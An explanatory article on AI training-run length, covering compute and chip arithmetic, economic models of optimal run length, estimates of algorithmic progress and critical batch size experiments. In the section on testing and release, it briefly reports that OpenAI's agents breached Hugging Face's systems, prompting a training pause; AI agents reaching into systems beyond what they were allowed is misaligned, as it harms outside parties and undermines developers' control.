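# Do AI capability gains need long training, or can they arrive quickly?

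## What takes time in building an AI system

Developers build AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude by training neural networks. A network's parameters are numbers that start out random, and during training a program adjusts them repeatedly so that the network gets better at some task, usually predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers disagree about how long training must last before a system reaches a given level of ability, and about whether an ability can appear suddenly. The answers affect how much warning people would have before a much more capable system arrived.

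Part of the trouble is the word "long", which can refer to four different quantities.

### Four quantities

Calendar time is the time between one generation of models and the next. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, puts the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about eleven weeks later. Those dates don't show how long either model took to train, because work on the two may have overlapped, or the second may have reused most of the first.

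Wall-clock time is how long a single training run lasts from start to finish. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports that this is usually two to four months for leading systems.

Training time also depends on the number of serial steps. In each step, the program feeds the model a batch of data, works out how to change the parameters, and changes them. Each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the steps must run one after another. Extra chips can make a step faster or let it take in more data, but only up to a point.

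The last quantity is the total amount of training, which people measure as either experience or compute. Experience is the amount of data the model processes, usually counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts a token each time the model processes it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. As a rule of thumb, a language model's training compute is about six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens.

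Training runs that use more compute do not always take more steps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, trained for 1,907,359 steps on about 4 trillion tokens in its first stage. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about four hundred times larger, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training schedule of 1,200,000 steps. By the rule of six, the larger model took more than a thousand times as much compute. Its developers fit that compute into fewer steps by using larger batches, which grew from 4 million tokens at the start of training to 16 million by the end.

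Some steps also take much longer than others. In reinforcement learning (RL), where a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes, the model must write out its attempts before it can learn from them. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports an RL run of just 300 steps that took 76.4 hours. The median step took 889 seconds, about 87% of which was spent generating answers.

### Chips, speed and days

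Compute and wall-clock time are tied together by a simple identity, which the JRC sets out for regulators:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another. The JRC gives a typical utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models.

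A hypothetical training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (close to that of Nvidia's H100) and running at 40% utilisation. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With 200,000 chips at the same utilisation, a run with the same compute and data takes about 72 days. These chip counts are realistic. Axios reports that OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run yet.

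We can test the identity on Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It took about 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024, at roughly 41% utilisation. The identity gives about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the rule of six about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A gap of about this size is expected because the reported days include crashes and restarts. At 8 million tokens a batch, the run took around 690,000 steps, or one every five or six seconds.

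Utilisation can change a lot from one training stage to the next. *Thomson* (2026) estimates it at 85% for continued pretraining and 35% for the first stage of RL. Small stages can therefore take longer than their compute would suggest. In *EngGPT2* (2026), a middle stage of training used about 2% as much compute as pretraining but took seven days, compared with 23 for pretraining, mostly because the developers gave it an eighth as many chips.

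A long training run may only mean that the developer had few chips. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimated 215 days for a model of 40 billion parameters. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). The start-up Arcee AI needed 33 days to train a model of about 400 billion parameters on only 2,048 chips, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. The Microsoft and Arcee models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so their training took less computation than their total parameter counts suggest.

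The research institute Epoch AI finds that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also sees economic reasons for developers to keep runs shorter than about nine months.

### From experiments to release

The run that produces a model with a name is one stage among several.

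Before a model's final training run, developers try out data mixtures and training methods on small models, produce artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. Their estimates for the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, over slightly later periods, were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of FLOP could be higher. Even so, the length of a final run is a poor guide to how long the preceding research took.

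Pretraining comes next, the long stage in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Post-training then shapes the model using worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and RL. It can take much less compute than pretraining. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending, it assumed that training the early "o-series" reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train their base models.

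Ettinger and colleagues report that training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, with 47 for pretraining and nine for post-training. Some of the work ran in parallel. After the main run, they trained two copies of the model side by side on 100 billion tokens each and merged the results. In post-training, they tried four learning rates (settings for how far each step moves the parameters) at once, for 36 hours. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and after releasing the model, the team continued the best run for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1. The 56 days exclude most of the research, because the team had already worked out its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

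The last round of post-training still has to wait until the base model is nearly finished. Microsoft finished pretraining MAI-Base-2 in September 2026, and Exame reported in mid-October that post-training was still under way.

Testing and release can add weeks unrelated to learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards. It restarted a large RL run for later versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before Astra's release. Governments can also cause delays. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

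Over several years, the pace of AI progress may depend on how quickly computing capacity can be built. Earlier GPT generations each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that repeating this every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he calls unrealistic. Repeating it every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which might be feasible. However, companies can release new models without waiting for that much capacity. GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, although Epoch AI thinks its development as a whole probably used more.

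### What extra compute buys

More training usually makes a model better, with diminishing returns. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, its data or its compute. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, credit a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues with giving developers a recipe for spending compute well, and a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues with improving on it. A common form is

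L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token and C is the training compute. E is the error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. The second term, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error.

Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. On the 100,000 chips of the earlier example, a tenfold increase in compute would stretch the run from 145 days to nearly four years. A developer would instead look for more chips, or for a better algorithm that gets a lower error from the same compute.

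Abilities may not grow smoothly even though the formula is smooth. The formula predicts average error over a huge amount of text, and that average can change only slightly while performance on one kind of problem changes a lot.

### Three things people call a jump

A model's capabilities can jump within a single training run. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it trains, and find that one checkpoint can fail at a task while another saved shortly afterwards succeeds.

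A sudden jump in ability can also appear when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. An ability that is near zero in the smaller models and plainly present in the larger ones is usually called an emergent ability. Such a comparison can't show how quickly a model learned anything. The jump may also depend on how finely the test measures. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models score no better than chance on many mathematics and coding tasks, so they compared the models by measuring how well each one predicted the text of the correct answers. This measure picks up progress before a model gets any answer fully right.

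The third kind occurs between releases, when a new product does much better than the one before it. Forecasters call a single advance a discontinuity if it equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. The size of the gap between releases depends partly on the release schedule. If a company improves its models steadily but releases them half as often, the gap will be twice as large.

A skill can appear suddenly even in a long training run, so the length of a run doesn't determine how abruptly skills appear. Suppose a model has to get all ten parts of a task right. Over a 145-day run, its chance of success on each part rises in a straight line from 50% to 100%, and success on one part doesn't affect the others. Halfway through, its chance is 75% on each part but under 6% on the whole task. Its chance on the whole task reaches 35% on day 116 and then climbs to 100% over the last 29 days.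 Someone who tested only the whole task would see very little progress for months and then a sharp rise. Real skills needn't follow this pattern, and for some, success on the individual parts may also change abruptly.

### Strong and weak versions of the two claims

People who say that long training is necessary, or that gains can come fast, may mean something bold or something modest.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
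|---|---|---|
| Long training is necessary (strong) | No system can reach expert human ability across most fields without months or years of wall-clock training, however many chips it has, because too many steps must follow one another. | A developer trains a system from scratch in a few days on a very large number of chips, and it reaches that level. |
| Long training is necessary (weak) | With present methods and chips, a frontier model needs so much compute and data that training it takes weeks or months. | A developer matches the frontier from scratch with a small fraction of the compute, and without using another model's output. |
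| Gains can come fast (strong) | A system can go from modest ability to far beyond human experts in days or weeks, with no sign of it in earlier measurements. | Closely spaced checkpoints and releases keep showing that important abilities rise gradually enough to forecast. |
| Gains can come fast (weak) | Particular skills can improve greatly in days or weeks, usually in a model that has already had long pretraining. | Short training adds little across many skills, and large gains arrive only with a new pretraining run. |

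The two weak claims are compatible, and much of the argument consists of one side defending its weak claim against the other side's strong one. One clear counterexample would refute the strong claim about long training, whereas the strong claim about fast gains loses plausibility only as gradual results accumulate in cases where a jump should have appeared.

Whether a capability gain counts as fast depends on whether one counts only the last stage of training or also the earlier training it builds on. Olmo 3.1 took only 21 extra days of RL, but they started from a model that had already been trained for weeks. A company can also build on earlier training indirectly, by training on the answers of a rival's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way.

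## Economic models of how long a training run should last

Sevilla and colleagues built a simple model to work out when a training run becomes too long to be worthwhile. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer that starts a very long run commits to chips and methods that will become outdated, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it.

### Why the best run lasts 1/g

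Suppose a developer has a fixed sum of money and must finish by a deadline, T. It buys all its chips on the day it starts, S, and runs them until the deadline. The computing speed that a dollar buys rises exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

Here H₀ is the speed per dollar at time zero and g is the yearly rate of improvement. The total compute per dollar is the speed the developer bought multiplied by the time left to use it:

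F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

Starting later raises H(S) and shrinks T − S. At the best starting date the derivative with respect to S is zero:

dF/dS = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

H(S) is never zero, so the bracket must be, which gives T − S = 1/g. The date of the deadline drops out.

Waiting a day to start training makes each remaining day more productive by a fixed percentage, g, but leaves one fewer day to train. Waiting is worthwhile when years remain, because losing a day hardly matters, but not when only a few weeks remain. The two effects balance when the time remaining is 1/g.

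Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that chips' performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. That makes g about 0.28 per year and the best run about 3.6 years long.

Under the same formula, a developer who misses the best length by a month or two loses very little compute. Even a run of half the best length reaches 82% of the maximum compute, and a run of twice the best length reaches 74%.

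### Adding algorithms and growing budgets

Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. Researchers count this as a rise in effective compute, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. The model adds the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to that of hardware. Sevilla and colleagues took their figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found a 44-fold gain over seven years in computer vision, or a rate of 0.54 a year. The best length for a run is then 1/(0.28 + 0.54), or 1.2 years.

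Growing budgets are another reason to wait. Spending on the largest runs was rising at a rate of about 1.03 a year, much faster than chips were improving.

| What improves while the developer waits | Calculation | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1/0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1/0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1/1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1/1.85 | 6.5 months |
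| Hardware and budgets, adding chips during the run | 1/0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets, adding chips during the run | solved numerically | 10.2 months |

The last two rows assume that a developer can save a checkpoint, add new chips and continue training, rather than keep the same chips throughout. Growing budgets are then no longer a reason to delay a run, because money that arrives later can buy chips for a run already under way. The resulting run length returns to 3.6 years.

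Algorithms are harder to swap, since developers settle much of the training recipe at the start. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case that combines a fixed recipe with a growing stock of chips. The best length L satisfies

(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I)/(g_I + g_H)² × (e^((g_I + g_H)L) − 1) = 1

where g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of hardware, algorithms (software) and investment. If g_S is zero, the equation reduces to L = 1/g_H. With the rates above, L comes to 0.85 years, or 10.2 months.

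Epoch AI updated the simpler hardware-and-algorithms case in 2025. It left out budgets, reasoning that developers can now add chips mid-run with some engineering effort. It put algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year and hardware progress at a factor of 1.35. The model uses continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of those factors, 1.10 and 0.30. The best run length is therefore 1/(1.10 + 0.30) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, and Epoch's uncertainty about the inputs gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

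A newer hardware figure barely changes this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which would shorten the best run to 8.0 months. Algorithmic progress matters much more, because it accounts for nearly four-fifths of the combined rate. The best run lasts 5.7 months if algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, and just over a year if they improve twofold, the bottom.

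### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers don't agree on this rate even roughly. The 3-times figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

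*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two other estimates close to this one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year in 2025, and an estimate based on prices gives about 3 a year. The second comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It reached 3 by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

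Studies of recent models give much higher estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute to date. The compute needed fell by a median of 16× per year, or about 60× on a weighted average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made similar direct comparisons and found rates from 2× to 400× per year, with a median around 10×, but called the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× per year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

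Some of the spread in estimates comes from sparse data. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply an implausible fivefold gain in compute efficiency every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

The studies also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for matching a level of capability that someone else has already reached. A developer doing that can train on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, but a developer building the most capable model yet has no better model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model using 3% of the training compute.

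Some measured progress may also come from scale rather than the passage of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. By extrapolating to much larger models, the study estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over about a decade, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold for a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, so the exact totals are uncertain. Still, the finding is consistent with *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which found that the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across companies gave a gain of about 7.5-fold.

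| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Best run, with hardware at 1.35× |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as a yearly rate | 2.2× | 10.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 update | 3× | 8.6 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 7.1 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess in its review | 10× | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.9 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2.7 months |

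The lower rows probably overstate the case for short runs. The formula should count only the gains a developer gets by delaying the start of a run, and many recent gains don't require a delay. A team can apply a new post-training method to a model it has already pretrained, or mix better data into the last weeks of a run. But if AI systems take over much of the research and algorithms improve faster, the same formula gives shorter runs.

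Developers could narrow the range themselves, since they know how much compute their models used. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its models' pretraining perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same.

### How long runs have been

The estimate that run lengths grow by about 1.4 times a year is based on 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it was released. If this growth continues, Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

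A trend that reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 implies runs of about seven months in November 2026, but disclosed runs are much shorter. Epoch AI's table of run lengths since 2010 lists six models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. All six trained for between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for five fewer days. Much of the growth in run length since 2020 came before these models, with GPT-3 training for 15 days and Google's PaLM, in 2022, for 64.

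Later disclosures don't show runs lengthening either. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days and Arcee trained Trinity Large in 33, well under the 2023 figures. LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, took 133 days, but it used less compute than a model that ByteDance trained in 21 days the year before. But the table has no runs by Anthropic and none by OpenAI after GPT-4, so the largest recent runs could be longer without outsiders knowing.

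Two systems in the table trained for longer than 8.6 months. OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game, took 296 days, and DeepMind's DreamerV3 took 272. DreamerV3 used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so its run was long more because of how its developers trained it than because of how much computation it needed.

### Do developers really choose this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch and a Harvard student group, argues that they don't. It rejects the assumption that hardware improves smoothly. New chips arrive every one or two years, and most runs are much shorter than that, so a developer who delays by a month usually gets the same chip. It also objects that the model assigns the whole price of the chips to one run, although the developer can go on using them or rent them out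 afterwards.

The second objection suggests that training runs should be shorter. If developers could rent any number of chips for any period, the best plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous number for a very short run. That extreme plan wouldn't work because only a limited number of chips can usefully train one model at once.

The critique then tests the model on 95 past runs, and the model describes developers' behaviour poorly. The average run used a chip that was 2.54 years out of date, which gave about half the performance per dollar then available. Longer runs didn't use worse chips, though they should have if developers were trading hardware quality for training time. People associated with the open research group EleutherAI told the author that researchers find future hardware and algorithms too unpredictable to plan around. The model's limits on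 run length mostly held, since the longest run in the data lasted six months and exceeded only the strictest limit, which was then 5.4 months.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The critique finds that longer runs got much more compute per dollar and concludes that developers weren't optimising. But the model predicts that pattern for runs shorter than 1/g, and most versions of the limit were longer than any run in the data. The pattern shows that developers stopped early, but not that they would have gained by training for two years. The critique also repeats its tests on larger runs, but it counts runs above 10²⁰ FLOP as large, and Grok 3 used about 3.5 million times that. Arcee's 2026 run used Nvidia's recent B300 chips.

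Hardware does improve in jumps. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But these jumps can't change how long a training run should last by much, because algorithms supply most of the combined rate of improvement.

Sevilla and colleagues had already argued that the limit holds even if developers don't plan their runs this way. Many developers start runs at different times, and whoever starts nearest the best date ends up with the most compute. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because runs much shorter than the best length still get most of the maximum effective compute. If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run gets 67% of the maximum, and a company might gladly give up the other third to release its model five months earlier.

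Someone at Epoch mostly accepts this in a reply posted under the critique. In the commenter's view, developers mainly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The commenter still expects a limit of about a year to hold. Long runs also keep chips from other work. Josh You, quoted in Transformer, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them.

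So the critique is right that the model doesn't accurately describe how developers make decisions. The model is more defensible as an upper limit on training length, because most of what it leaves out makes long runs less attractive. Some omitted factors favor longer runs, however. For example, the EleutherAI group said that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through.

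### The final run within a development project

Even a correct limit on the length of the final run leaves out the research before it, which uses most of the compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute spending in 2024. The share for final runs was higher at MiniMax, but a single video model accounted for about 40% of its training costs, and without that model the share falls to about 12%.

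*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of where the rest can go. Beam's developers tried every change to the pretraining recipe on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. They scored each change by dividing the compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same error by the compute the new one used. If the old recipe needed 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one 10²⁰, the change would score 1.2. They kept a change only if it helped reliably across the ladder and didn't make training unstable or hurt performance on other tests. The larger models matter because, as a researcher who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 has said, many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

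Arcee's 33-day run also followed failures. The Decoder reports that in early attempts, parts of the network stopped receiving data and the model stopped improving. The team was short of time, so it introduced six fixes at once without testing each separately.

Shares of spending don't convert directly into shares of time, because a company can run hundreds of experiments at once. But they suggest that shortening the final run has a limited effect. Halving a three-month run saves six weeks, no matter how long the earlier research took. A company that already knows which ideas work could save far more time by skipping experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the two smaller companies, which could learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

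Developers find better algorithms through experiments that need the same chips as the final run, so a long final run can slow down the progress that would make the next one better. The formula leaves this out, because in it better algorithms arrive while the developer waits.

### What is worthwhile and what an ability requires

The same formula applies to a developer with no deadline who wants to reach a particular ability as soon as possible. Suppose the ability requires 24 months of training on the chips the developer can afford today, with today's algorithms. At Epoch's 2025 rates, effective compute per dollar grows about fourfold a year. If the developer starts now, training finishes in 24 months. If the developer waits nearly nine months, the same training takes 8.6 months, so it finishes about 17.5 months from now. If the ability required only six months of training, the developer should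 start at once.

The formula gives the 8.6 months, but the 24 and the six must come from elsewhere, so the model can't be used to work out how much training an ability requires. The lack of three-year training runs also doesn't show that every ability needs less than three years of training at present speeds, because a sensible developer who needed that much would wait and do it faster later. The calculation also assumes that any gain in computing speed shortens the run in proportion, which is true only while the developer can divide the work among more chips.

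## Experiments on how far training can be sped up with more chips

A developer with more chips can shorten a training run by processing more data in each step and taking fewer steps. The limit on this speedup determines whether a run is long because chips are scarce or because its steps must happen one after another.

### Why a larger batch can replace steps

In each step, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the error fastest. The gradient describes the slope only at the model's current position, so the program can't work out the next step in advance. It also can't take one very large step, because the slope is accurate only over a short distance.

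The program estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. Eight steps on small batches achieve roughly what one larger step on all eight batches would, because the noise averages out either way. With eight times as many chips, the developer can process those batches at the same time. But when batches are very large, any two give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch size hardly improves the step.

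The standard account of this trade-off comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. They derived the best possible improvement from one step with batch size B:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)

A training step would achieve the maximum improvement if its gradient had no noise. The gradient noise scale, B_noise, is roughly the variance of the gradient across individual examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient. With a batch size of B_noise, a step achieves half the maximum improvement.

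Over a whole run, this leads to two equations for reaching a given level of performance:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that level, even with unlimited data in each step. E_min is the least data that could reach it, with as many steps as necessary. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min, and the theory predicts it is close to the noise scale.

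| Batch size, relative to B_crit | Steps, relative to S_min | Data, relative to E_min |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 99 | 1.01 | 100 |

At the critical batch size, a training run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. A developer who uses nine times as many chips to process batches nine times as large trains the model only 1.8 times as fast and uses five times as much compute.

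McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and video games. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet, a standard image collection, to millions of game moments for an agent playing Dota 2, and it grew during training. Early on, almost any batch is enough to show how to improve the model, but later improvements are subtler and take more data to detect.

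### Measurements on language models

The theory assumes a simpler method of updating parameters than language-model developers use. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) therefore measured the critical batch size directly on two open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took checkpoints from throughout training and continued each one several times with different batch sizes, for 2 billion tokens each time. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose error stayed within 0.01 of the errors from smaller batches.

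In both models, the critical batch size followed a similar pattern: it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale, a common way to estimate the critical batch size, was too low by several orders of magnitude, so developers who relied on it would have used far more training steps than they needed.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model in three ways on about 658 billion tokens, including a short final stage. The first run kept the batch at 1,024 documents. The second started at that size and doubled it twice as the critical batch size rose, a method called batch-size warm-up. The third used 4,096 documents throughout.

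| Batch size | Approximate steps | Steps saved | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 157,000 | none | 2.5486 |
| Warm-up from 1,024 to 4,096 | 89,000 | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 39,000 | 75% | 2.5506 |

Warm-up saved 43% of the steps and gave a slightly lower error. But it did a little worse than the small-batch run at predicting the correct answers to test questions, so saving those steps may have slightly hurt the model's performance on them.

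The large-batch run took a quarter of the steps, and its final error was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's. It did about 2% worse on the test questions. These were single runs, and the gaps in final error are all smaller than the 0.01 tolerance used to define the critical batch size. Still, the results suggest that going past the critical size early in training does little harm to the model's performance.

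Large batches also did little harm in a much shorter training run. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The lowest error reached at each batch size differed by at most 0.004, even though the largest batch cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000.

Developers already use batches near the top of these ranges. Llama 3's training ended with batches of 16 million tokens. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of about 2 trillion tokens in which the batch size rose in six stages from 1 million tokens to about 25 million. The last third of the data took about 28,000 steps at the final batch size and would have taken more than 600,000 at the starting size. The researchers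 used this run to study learning rates, so it doesn't show how much data the larger batches wasted.

### Is there a minimum number of steps?

When developers hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only near the end, as is now common, a larger batch can need less data to reach the same error. The 2018 equations imply that it always needs more. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters trained with this schedule, using batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Small batches used data more efficiently at first, but larger batches needed less data to reach lower errors.

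Their revised formula keeps a minimum number of steps and adds a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches the target error. This makes sense if each step stays the same size, because the noise from small batches eventually stops progress. But they used the same learning rate for every batch size, and a lower one might have helped the small batches.

Tuning the learning rate didn't remove the two minimums in experiments by von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*. They studied models that produce text by repeatedly correcting a whole passage, instead of writing it from left to right, and fitted this relation:

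((S/S_min)^α − 1) × ((B/B_min)^α − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps, B is the batch size, and α was usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Both minimums rose as the target error fell, so a better model needed more steps even with an ideal batch size.

The minimum number of steps, S_min, was far below the number anyone would normally use. With α at 0.2, the run that uses the least data takes 32 times S_min. Halving its steps requires only about 12% more data, and cutting them to a quarter requires about 70% more. Cutting them to twice S_min requires over 50 times the data. With α at 0.1, the run that uses the least data takes about 1,000 times S_min. The largest batches in these experiments were only about a million tokens, so S_min is an extrapolation. The early part of the curve, where a developer can save many steps with a little extra data, matters more in practice.

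### Model size or amount of data

Most of the evidence suggests that the number of training steps depends mainly on the amount of data rather than model size. If larger models needed proportionally more steps, frontier training would quickly reach a limit on how much more chips could speed it up, because steps must run one after another.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a scaling law that treats steps and batch size separately:

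L = E + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. The other letters are fitted constants, and E is again the error that no training removes. For a fixed amount of data, the law predicts almost the same trade-off between steps and batch size for models of different sizes, each trained to the error it can reach on that data. More data changes the trade-off. Schaipp notes that Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern in experiments. It also fits the similar curves that Merrill and colleagues found for their two models.

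For a dataset of D tokens, Schaipp's best batch size is 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. The number of steps is D divided by the batch size, so it grows as D^0.434, and ten times the data needs only about 2.7 times the steps. If a developer uses a hundred times the compute by making both the model and the dataset ten times larger, the number of steps still grows only about 2.7 times, so most of the extra work can be spread across more chips.

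The best batch size isn't a hard ceiling either. Batches across roughly a fourfold range waste no more than 5% of the compute.

Schaipp fitted the law to small runs, so using it for the largest models means extrapolating a long way. On one of the two collections of runs, the fit put E at about zero, which can't be right because it would mean that a model could predict text perfectly. The law's estimate of the best batch size was more reliable than its estimate of the error, and closely matched an earlier estimate from the same runs.

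### Turning steps into days

A run of 100,000 steps at two seconds each takes 2.3 days, and a million such steps take 23 days. Running steps one after another therefore makes training last months only if each step must take several seconds or more.

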